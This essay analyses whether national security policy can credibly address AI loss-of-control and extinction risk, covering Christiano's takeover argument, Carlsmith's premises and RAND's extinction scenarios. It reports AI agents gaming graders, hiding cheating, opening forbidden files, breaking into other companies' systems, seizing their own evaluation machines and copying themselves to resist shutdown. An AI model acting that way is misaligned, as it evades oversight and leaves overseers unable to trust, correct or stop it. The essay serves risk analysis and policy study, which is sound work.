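# Whether governments can credibly address loss-of-control and extinction risks from AI through national security policy

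## Loss of control, extinction and what a credible policy requires

Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Some researchers and officials believe that advanced systems could permanently escape human control, and that this could lead to human extinction. Others consider the extinction risk speculative and expect companies and governments to manage AI much as they managed earlier technologies. States have begun to treat these risks as a matter of national security, which covers their intelligence services, armed forces, emergency powers and diplomacy. Whether they can address the risks credibly is a separate question from whether the danger is real. A government might take the danger seriously and still be unable to detect it in advance, or unwilling to act once it had.

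Much of the disagreement about the danger comes from different ideas of what kind of technology AI is. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, distinguishes three camps. The first regards current systems as overrated and fundamentally limited. The second expects "superintelligence", meaning systems more capable than humans, which nobody may be able to control. The third sees AI as a powerful but "normal" technology that firms, armies and bureaucracies will absorb over decades while humans stay in charge. Given evidence that AI speeds up hacking, the first camp would call the worry overrated, the second would want a revolutionary approach to regulation, and the third would expect defensive tools to catch up over a couple of decades.

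Expert warnings also leave the question open. Scientists advising the United Nations found no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, as Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported, and the United Nations (2026) announced their findings with a warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with the technology. But in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) reported cybersecurity experts' view that familiar security and policy measures can largely control the risks of large language models. Both could be right, because people can have decent control over present systems without a guarantee that they will control future ones. Some in the security establishment nonetheless share the worry, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*. In July 2026, agents from the developer OpenAI broke into the systems of another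 company, Hugging Face, during a test.

Governments therefore face what the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but the harm may occur while they wait for conclusive data.

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or terminal and adjusting its plan to the results. Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. It can lead to loss of control, but Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that a malfunction can too, and that solving misalignment would not rule out malfunctions.

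### Losing control, takeover and extinction

Loss of control, AI takeover and human extinction are different events, though people often argue about them as if they were one. In a takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals hold decisive power and people can no longer stop them. A company can lose control of an agent for a weekend without a takeover, and a takeover might leave humanity alive but subordinate. A faulty military system that set off a nuclear war could conceivably kill everyone through a nuclear winter, without any AI having taken power. Someone can consistently think that losses of control are already common, that takeover is doubtful and that extinction is remote.

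Official definitions blur these distinctions in different ways. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term "loss of control" for systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues illustrate the gap with a real case in which a coding system wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing. The European wording, read literally, covers that accident, but the *Safety Report* wording does not, because regaining control was simple. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still and includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". The UN's scientific panel, according to *‘Significant loss of control’* in the Hindustan Times, uses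 a practical threshold close to the European one.

Stix and colleagues, writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to replace the single term with grades. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They then placed each scenario by severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), with economic cost standing in for both. The result was three grades:

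- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it easily. The deleted database is an example.
- Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but not impossible, to contain. In "CyberChain Reaction", a scenario from the research institute RAND, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the systems offline, but recovery is slow.
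- Strict loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction, as four of the 12 scenarios do.

The line between deviation and the higher grades comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once it cost $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell into the bounded grade and none into deviation. The scheme is less precise than it looks. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so their graph can't show an event that does little damage but cannot be stopped, or one that does enormous damage but ends within an hour. They also left human disempowerment out of scope, so a takeover that people survived does not clearly fit any grade.

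Even so, the appropriate government tools depend largely on the grade. The developer can usually repair a deviation, and ordinary liability law can cover the damage. The state needs only a report of the deviation, since small failures may be early signs of larger ones. A bounded loss of control calls for emergency plans, people with the authority to disconnect servers, and backup systems for hospitals and ports. Strict loss of control leaves no opportunity to respond, so it has to be prevented. Prevention must also be international, because events in one country could cause a catastrophe in all of them. In its summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research warns that conflating the grades invites overreaction to minor failures and too little preparation for serious ones.

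Officials have to choose their tools before anyone can be sure which grade of loss of control they are dealing with. Stix and colleagues describe loss of control as a "creeping problem", in which the moment of losing control may be hard to identify and one grade may cascade into the next.

### The tools of national security

National security policy is what a state does through its intelligence, defence, emergency, export-control and diplomatic powers to protect itself from grave threats. Seven of its tools bear on AI:

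- Through intelligence gathering, agencies learn what foreign AI projects can do and who is trying to steal or sabotage domestic ones.
- In classified testing, cleared government staff probe a model for dangerous abilities and keep the details secret.
- Compulsory reporting obliges developers to tell the state about powerful models, test results or serious incidents.
- Emergency powers let the executive order immediate action, such as disconnecting a data centre, where the law provides for it.
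- Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to certain countries.
- Deterrence uses the threat of a costly response to dissuade another state or a company from a dangerous act.
- Diplomacy produces warning channels, shared rules and agreements that each side can check.

Mahmood (2026) argues for using such tools in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a US think tank. He says AI is "no ordinary consumer product" and that releases of the most capable systems are now "national security events". He wants the government to test frontier models independently, tighten export controls, prepare for AI-enabled cyber and biological crises, and be able to track and perhaps disable dangerous projects abroad.

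This differs greatly from how states regulate products. A regulator of cars or medicines typically publishes its standards, consults on them, applies them to every seller and defends its decisions in court, which takes years. Security agencies can act within hours on the authority of a president or minister, and they can keep their reasons secret. The speed is attractive when the technology changes every few months, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a classified test was any good or whether officials acted on the result.

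Security policy also starts from an adversary, so it fits loss of control poorly. Mahmood's essay is mostly about hostile states, terrorists and thieves, and it gives large-scale malfunction one sentence. Mahmood would require foreign adversaries to prove by technical means that they are not using AI to threaten Americans. Government testing would help if an American company lost control of its own system, but most of his other measures would not. He also wants the government to speed up AI adoption and widen the American lead, so the same officials would have to both promote the industry and restrain it.

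Governments also face a practical obstacle because private companies are building frontier AI, whereas nuclear weapons and the internet started inside government, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. The state does not possess the dangerous systems and may be slow to learn that something has gone wrong. According to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026), an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health-statistics portal in June 2026 without direction from a malicious actor, and OpenAI did not notify the authorities until September.

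### Four tests of credibility

During the Cold War, the economist Thomas Schelling worked on a version of the problem of making a policy credible. His *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) observes that many threats commit a person to something he would rather not do when the time comes. Once the threat has failed, carrying it out only hurts both sides, and the other party knows this. Such a threat works only if the person making it can visibly arrange his own incentives so that he would carry it out. Promises have the same weakness whenever the person making them could gain by cheating.

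Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, argues that the deterrent value of a threat is proportional to *p* − *q*, where *p* is the probability that a government punishes someone who crosses a line and *q* is the probability that it punishes someone who does not. A government that punishes everyone therefore has no deterrent effect, because obeying does not make punishment less likely.

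For a dangerous AI project, *p* is the probability that four conditions all hold. The project must be within the government's reach, and the government must notice it (detection), have the means to stop it (power) and be willing to use them (commitment). If each condition has an 80% probability, given the ones before it, then *p* is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The 80% figure is illustrative, but if any of the probabilities is zero, *p* is zero. These conditions are drawn from the theory, although neither Schelling nor Myerson lists them. The following sections use them to test government measures.

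Detection means that the government would learn of the danger in time. Schelling insisted that threats must attach to visible acts, and that a bargain may have to name something observable even when the parties care about something else. An employer cannot watch every employee, so he treats a specified loss of stock as evidence of theft. Nuclear inspectors likewise account for uranium and plutonium because they cannot measure an intention to build a bomb. In AI, the visible acts might be skipping a safety test or giving an agent unrestricted internet access. Penalties for such acts can also help deter accidents, because they apply while a company is still deciding on precautions. Once it has lost control of its system, it cannot obey a threat. Good observable signs are hard to find, however. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous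 abilities could go unnoticed before release. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what the systems can do.

Power is the legal authority and practical means to stop the danger. A government without it can bluff for a while. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that Soviet rockets would "fly automatically" if the United States sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin. Schelling says in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his later book *Arms and Influence*, that Khrushchev may not have had any such missiles at the time. Bluffing is a poor model for AI policy because a runaway system has to be physically or digitally stopped, whereas a human rival may back down before an empty threat.

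Commitment means that the government would act even when doing so hurts its own interests, and that others expect it to. The Marshall Plan, which sent American aid to Europe after the Second World War, shows how this can fail. In 1950 the agency running it announced that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the rest. Because it had not fixed the base figures, nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, so this policy was not plausible. Schelling advised leaving little room for discretion and breaking a large threat into small ones. A threat to cut aid slightly for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe than a threat to end it altogether. The same reasoning suggests that graduated penalties for AI developers would be more credible than a single threat to close a leading company, which would hurt the country's economy.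 Myerson is warier of precise rules, since people find unexpected ways to satisfy the wording. He prefers general principles, with independent observers to judge whether the government has kept its word. He also stresses restraint, which here means that a developer that complies must be able to expect the state to leave it alone.

Reach means that the policy also affects developers and states outside the government's jurisdiction. Schelling observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but some Frenchmen doubted they would defend France. He wrote that, as a first approximation, threats to defend the homeland are credible even if unstated, while threats about what happens abroad have to be made credible. Pandemics show why a government cannot act only at home, since an outbreak anywhere can spread everywhere and the first alert has to come from the country where it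 starts. AI partly reverses Schelling's pattern. A government has the most legal power over its own companies but least wants to harm them. It may be willing to stop a rival's project but have no lawful or safe way to do so.

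## The argument that AI could take control and cause extinction

Paul Christiano gave the fullest recent statement of this argument in the Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto in November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training technique that made today's chatbots possible. From 2024 to 2026 he led safety work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. He now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Since September 2026 he has also sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee, which has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model, according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). He gave the lectures in a personal capacity.

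His central claim is that the risk of an AI takeover is high within three years and meaningful within six to 12 months. After a takeover, he says, anyone who tried to stop the systems, including the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

Christiano has argued along these lines for years. In the workshop talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), he warned his audience that what followed would be "a little bit on the crazier end". By 2026 he could point to recorded behaviour and measured trends. He has interests on both sides. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports the news site Gizmodo's remark that some AI safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them do it, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop there. But a slowdown of the kind he recommends would hurt the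 company whose foundation he helps to govern.

The argument starts with training, which rewards high scores and so can teach a system to cheat. Penalties for cheating can teach it to cheat less visibly. According to the argument, AI also speeds up AI research, which soon produces large numbers of far more capable systems. If those systems act against people, people may be unable to shut them down.

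### How training could produce a motive

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score only approximates what the developer wants. Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026) gives the example of a company that asks an agent to fix a faulty program and judges the result with automatic tests. The agent can pass by fixing the program or by altering the tests. Researchers call exploiting a loophole in this way reward hacking, though the term does not imply that the system intends to cheat as a person would.

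The phenomenon goes back at least to 2016. Infobae's *El lado oscuro del algoritmo* (2026) recounts how Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded the AI developer Anthropic, described a program that year that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game but instead circled endlessly in a corner collecting bonuses. Recent systems do the same kind of thing in more consequential settings. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, built a test called CheatBench with very hard tasks in ten categories and hid a file containing the answer in each task. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* reports that Grok 4.6 tried to cheat in 81.5% of cases and that OpenAI's Astra, the most honest model in the test, did so in 48.2%. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of the game tasks but in all of those that involved writing reports or answering knowledge questions.

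These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because nobody had told the models not to use the file. But in one log, after seven failed attempts at designing a protein, a model from Anthropic's Opus line found another agent's finished calculations and opened the file even though it had written that it should not look at or copy them.

Christiano argues that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Suppose a grader catches 70% of cheating attempts. The penalty makes those kinds of attempt rarer, but the other 30% still earn full marks, so training continues to reinforce them. The work that passes is then an unknown mixture of honest work and undetected cheating. Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, compares the fixes to whack-a-mole, because a subtler trick follows each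 one that developers remove. According to *MIT Technology Review*, whose reporting Infobae summarises, the behaviour is not dangerous at present and a human researcher could still spot faked work. But the magazine is concerned that faked work will become harder to spot as the deception improves, and that the deception could eventually corrupt research on AI safety itself.

A habit of cheating at programming would matter more if it spread to other behaviour. In August 2026 Anthropic trained a model in programming environments with known loopholes. The model learned to exploit them, and in simulated cybersecurity tests it also broke out of an isolated area and tried to obtain credentials. Exame notes that Anthropic designed the experiment to provoke this, so it does not show that agents in ordinary use are looking for ways out. But it does suggest that developers cannot assume a bad habit will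 stay within the kind of task where a model learned it.

Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, makes a more theoretical argument in *The loss of control of AI* (2026). He argues that an agent that maximises its long-term reward does best by controlling the reward completely, which means blocking human control. The incentive applies only where the agent can confidently succeed, so it could stay dormant in weak systems and appear in strong ones. Cohen's proposed remedies include making the agent pessimistic, so that it avoids actions whose results it cannot predict; training it to imitate people; and making it myopic, so that it pursues only immediate reward. All of these seem to make the system less capable. A company that adopted one would fall behind a company that did not, so Cohen concludes that avoiding a race to the bottom will require international coordination.

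Developers also cannot just find an unwanted aim in the program and delete it. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the magazine Persuasion that developers grow these systems more than they build them, and compared the result to a strange alien organism. Christiano thinks no available fix is dependable yet. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he expects his own invention, training on human feedback, to break down at some point because it is very hard to scale. The Alignment Research Center is working on an alternative, and he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

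Wanting a high score is still far from wanting to rule the world. Christiano connects the two by arguing that people would interrupt a system they caught tampering with its grader, so a sufficiently capable system might come to treat humans as another obstacle and consider how to overcome them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they also took over the machines running their own evaluation. Christiano says this followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, but that the agents did not escalate to treating humans as obstacles or seeking complete control.

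The argument depends mostly on those two escalations, and nobody has observed either in a real incident of any size. The blogger thezvi (2026) largely agrees with Christiano but, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, lists ways the process could end earlier. The system could collect its reward and not seek further control, it could stop because of the risks, or people could notice before the damage became irreversible.

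### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The argument is more urgent if capable systems are close, and Christiano thinks they may be very close because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. In his second lecture he argued that AI had achieved more in mathematics in October 2026 than in the previous decade, and he asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning. He conceded that machine learning is "messier" and depends more on scarce computing power, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), but it also attracts far more money and attention. By November he thought a sustained acceleration was about two-thirds likely, up from about 50% two months earlier, though he had little confidence in the data behind the new estimate.

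AI self-improvement would not necessarily accelerate. Suppose the first round of improvement takes a year. If each later round takes half as long as the one before, ten rounds take about two years. If each takes 0.8 times as long, ten rounds take about four and a half years. But if good ideas become harder to find faster than AI helps to find them, each round might take 1.1 times as long as the last, and ten rounds would take about 16 years. These numbers are illustrative, but small differences in how long each round takes relative to the last can greatly change the total time.

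The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When Owain Evans gave the previous year's Hinton Lectures, the horizon was doubling every seven months, and in *Lecture 2* he thought it plausible that models would complete month-long computer tasks by 2031. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though later estimates by others were closer to four months. By May 2026, METR could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because METR's tasks do not reliably measure longer horizons.

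A horizon at 50% success can mislead, because few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success, but fell to 27 minutes when METR required 80%, about the same as for older models. Christiano cites a different measure, a Center for AI Safety test that uses jobs of about ten hours that companies had given to freelancers. AI systems did fewer than 2% of these jobs acceptably a year earlier, and now do around 40%. Both measures show rapid progress, but not how much of it AI itself is causing.

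In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of this trend, in which Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. That is a long extrapolation from half a year's growth. Anthropic also used its own models to produce the ratings, and the share of work that a system leads doesn't measure the speed of the work, because a company could hand over the easy quarter of its research while people still set the pace of the rest.

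In the same month Anthropic stated in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a new model, that it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, appeared to overturn this finding, which had looked like good evidence against an imminent runaway in AI progress. Cunningham, Rush and colleagues wrote it after 11 weeks with the company's internal data and about 15 interviews with key staff. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

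The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because METR measured the whole acceleration and the system card concerned only the part due to AI. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but called that number very uncertain. If AI caused 80% of a speed-up from 1 to 1.9, it accounts for a factor of about 1.7, which is less than a doubling. The newer data do suggest a rising trend, though. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 included models that Anthropic had not released.

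METR also gave reasons to doubt its estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's staff believed that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated their answers as very weak evidence. Staff gave them with little effort in informal polls, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

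So far, AI mostly assists with the company's work. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, understood METR to have concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though the pace could by default increase further. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, having changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the work.

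A doubling is also well short of the most alarming scenario, ten years of AI progress in a single year, which Christiano considered in his interview on the *Dwarkesh Podcast*. Anthropic's measured rate would have to rise about fivefold to reach that, and nobody has shown that it will. But METR staff had not expected a substantial acceleration even this year, according to thezvi, and recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of progress.

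A government would struggle to check any of this. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument for withholding them from competitors, but not from a security agency with cleared staff. Without such access, officials depend on companies to judge themselves, and the results have been uneven. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case that the risk from automated research was low and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Among other faults, the case relied on a small staff survey and left out the possibility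 that AI would speed up research substantially before automating all of it, which METR's later numbers suggest is roughly what happened.

### Why many agents might be hard to stop

An AI system with a motive to resist people also needs an opportunity to do so. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith distinguishes the options an AI system has from how it evaluates them. The distinction is useful for policy because safety measures can work on either. Developers can try to give a system better aims, or monitor and restrict it so closely that bad aims do little harm.

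Christiano expects the options to grow very quickly. In the second lecture, BetaKit reported, he said that if progress continues at the pace seen since 2018, there could be billions of AI systems within four years, each better than any human expert at every task, much faster at thinking and relentless in pursuing its goals. He describes them as a "second species" that outnumbers and outsmarts humans. There could be so many because a developer that has trained one capable system can run as many copies as its computers allow, whereas a human expert takes decades to train.

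He thinks such systems could overpower institutions in several ways. They could break into computer networks, influence politics through persuasion and manipulation, take control of drones and robots, or design new weapons. A system would not need all of these abilities. One very good at persuasion could recruit people to do the physical work, and one very good at hacking could seize existing machines.

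In the spring of 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for an early form of this problem. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. This is far less than overpowering a state, and "plausibly" is a weak word, but an independent evaluator with unusual access did not rule out the earliest stage of AI taking control.

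Christiano thinks that simply turning the machines off is harder than it sounds, and there are several reasons why it might be.

People have to notice that AI systems are misbehaving before they can stop them. Christiano expects humans to find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow, so they will have to rely on AI systems to review the work of other AI systems. If penalties have taught some of those systems to hide their cheating, the reviews may be least reliable when they matter most. Christiano doubts that today's methods of risk assessment and governance are mature enough to detect the problem and respond to it.

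To shut agents down, people also need working control of the computers. Agents that have taken over the machines monitoring them, as happened on a small scale in July, can interfere with the shutdown. They may also have copied themselves elsewhere. A government can order one data centre to disconnect, but to stop every copy it would need to know where each one was running and have some authority over each place.

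Another obstacle is that once companies, hospitals and armies depend on AI systems, switching them off does damage of its own, and anyone who does so falls behind competitors who don't. Christiano suggests that a company might be unable to bear the losses from undoing an incident like July's if it involved much more capable models. As with Schelling's problem of threats that hurt the person who carries them out, everyone may agree in advance that a dangerous system should go offline and then hesitate when the time comes.

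Finally, Christiano said on the podcast, as thezvi quotes him, that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, there was a good chance that someone would steal it or it would leak. Thezvi adds that a company can hardly protect a model from a hostile state's spies while running it on several cloud services around the world. After a theft, the developer would be in a close race with someone less careful, and pausing would look much less attractive. Christiano would therefore slow development now and spend the time on security, governance and risk management, so that pausing later is a real option.

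These obstacles are plausible, but they don't show that shutdown would fail. They depend heavily on how early people act. A few hundred agents on one company's servers would be much easier to shut down than billions spread through the economy. Thezvi thinks many people doubt that an incident could grow from the first situation into the second, and suspects that this doubt explains much of the disagreement about takeover.

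### The odds, and how they depend on the premises

Christiano said that if people developed AI in the fastest and easiest way they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real probability is much lower, because he does not expect developers to take the fastest path. Even with realistic government responses, he considers the risk exceptionally high. The condition is easy to omit when repeating his estimate. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published lectures, spoke of driving the risk "down from 50%", as though that were Christiano's estimate of the actual risk.

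He also said that no quantitative model supports any number and that there is no class of similar past events from which to calculate one, so an estimate of 10%, 50% or 90% would be a subjective opinion. His own estimates have changed considerably. In September 2026 he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae. In November he told the podcast that the risk over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He said his view had changed because of how well AI now does at research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and because of METR's findings at Anthropic. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he guessed that failure to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure measures lost value across all outcomes, not the probability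 of takeover.

He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. If only a superintelligent system could take over, a 10% risk of takeover in that year implies about a 30% chance that such a system would do so. Someone who accepted his view of the danger but thought superintelligence within a year was only 3% likely would put the one-year risk at about 1%. Disagreement about the risk over the next 12 months is therefore largely about how soon superintelligence will arrive.

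Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides the argument that AI could take over by 2070 into six premises and assigns a probability to each. It focuses on systems that plan, understand their strategic situation, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, hacking and persuasion. The table gives shortened versions of the premises, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

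| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do very great damage, on the order of $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
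| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate, and by 2022 he put it above 10%.

Changing one premise can change the result substantially. If the probability that safe systems will be much harder to build is 80% instead of 40%, the product doubles to about 10%. If the probability that the damage grows into permanent disempowerment is 10% instead of 40%, because people would nearly always contain it, the product falls to 1.3%. Anyone who gives any premise a probability of zero has rejected the whole argument.

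The evidence on speed mainly affects the first two rows. Someone who now regards it as certain that companies can and will build such systems would replace 65% and 80% with 100%, and the product would rise to just under 10%. That is still far below Christiano's even odds. To reach them, the three rows on unintended power-seeking, great damage and permanent disempowerment would each have to be at about 79%. The last row is excluded because Christiano's figure refers to takeover. Most of the difference between the two estimates concerns whether developers can make systems safe and whether people can contain unsafe ones. Part of it comes from Christiano's condition, since Carlsmith was estimating what would happen on the path he expected, over a longer period.

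Multiplying premises has drawbacks. Many people hesitate to give any step more than 90%, and six steps at 90% each come to only 53%, so dividing an argument finely enough can make almost anything look unlikely. The product also leaves out routes to disaster that do not pass through all six premises. It can also be too high if someone estimates each step separately and forgets that, if the earlier premises hold, people will have seen serious accidents and become more careful. Carlsmith's list is mainly useful for showing people where they disagree, and the 5% estimate is less important.

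### Would a takeover mean extinction?

Carlsmith's last premise concerns existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. It covers anything that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, and Christiano used the term in much the same way in 2021. A world in which everyone lives but no human decision matters might qualify. The 95% in the table is therefore not the probability of extinction.

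In the lectures, Christiano considers it reasonably likely that many people would die during an AI takeover, or soon afterwards if they could not keep the environment habitable. He adds that a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody died. He also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. That claim requires a lower probability than it seems to, because AI only has to be more likely to kill them than any other single cause, such as heart disease.

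In the RAND report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity. They looked for counterexamples by taking three dangers that people already worry about and considering whether an AI system could make each one cause human extinction.

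The researchers judged nuclear war the least likely to cause extinction. Even if an AI system could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, because humans are so numerous and live in so many places. A nuclear winter comes from soot that burning cities send into the atmosphere, and the researchers doubted that the fires could produce enough of it. Such a war could still kill billions of people and end many states.

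The researchers were more worried about engineered pathogens. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach and kill everyone. One that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, which might well be enough for the species to recover. The researchers thought a combination of pathogens could plausibly approach 100% lethality. But isolated communities would cut themselves off once they saw what was happening, so an AI system aiming at extinction would have to find the survivors and kill them by other means.

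In the geoengineering scenario, an AI system deliberately makes the planet uninhabitable. Ordinary global warming would not be enough, because people would move to the places that remained bearable. But some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide and persist for a very long time. A system that manufactured enormous quantities of them could in principle make the whole Earth too hot for humans to survive. It would need to control a great deal of chemical production and keep the factories running without anyone intervening.

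The researchers could not show in any of the three scenarios that AI would definitely be an extinction threat, and they could not rule it out either. They concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and would not happen by accident. An AI system would need four things:

- an objective to cause extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
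- the ability to persuade people to help it, or to deceive them, for long enough to avoid detection
- the ability to survive and keep operating without human maintenance.

This is a useful corrective to the idea that a sufficiently clever system would wipe out humanity overnight, but it is less reassuring than it may first appear. The starting hypothesis fails only if a scenario is conclusive, and almost no forecast about a future technology could meet that standard. A study that leaves such a hypothesis standing has not shown that extinction is unlikely. A system that had already taken over in Christiano's sense would also control physical infrastructure and be able to outwit people, and it would probably have found a way to do without human maintenance, though it might lack the objective of causing extinction.

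The remaining disagreement is over whether AI could cause extinction without aiming to. Humans have wiped out many species unintentionally by clearing their habitats. Christiano is similarly concerned that AI systems with no interest in killing anyone might use land, energy and the atmosphere for their own purposes until the environment was no longer habitable for people. RAND's analysis is still relevant here, because people are so widespread and adaptable that the side effects would have to be planetary in scale and continue for a long time. That might be realistic for an economy of billions of agents expanding over decades, but it is much less realistic for a rogue system in its first week.

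The probability of extinction through takeover is the probability of takeover multiplied by the probability that a takeover kills everyone. If the second probability were 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration, Christiano's 50% would correspond to a 10% chance of extinction, and Carlsmith's original 5.4% for permanent disempowerment to about 1%. A government could reasonably treat either as a grave threat, but measures against extinction differ from measures against takeover. Better pandemic surveillance, smaller nuclear arsenals and controls on the most potent greenhouse gases would make extinction harder to bring about, whoever attempted it, but would do much less to stop AI systems from taking power.

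### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose control without an AI rebellion. It begins with why economies, governments and cultures serve human interests even moderately well. One reason is deliberate control, such as voting and consumer choice. The other is that these institutions have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to make things and pass them on, so an institution that treats people badly enough eventually stops working.

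If AI can do more and more work better and more cheaply than people, companies and governments will need people less. Each step may be sensible, as when a company replaces staff because its competitors have done so, or a ministry adopts automated advice because it is better than its officials' advice. As wages become a smaller part of the economy, ordinary people have less to spend and firms have less reason to cater to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies depends less on its citizens' consent, much as some oil-rich states can ignore their populations. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse an unjust order, which the machines that replace them may not do.

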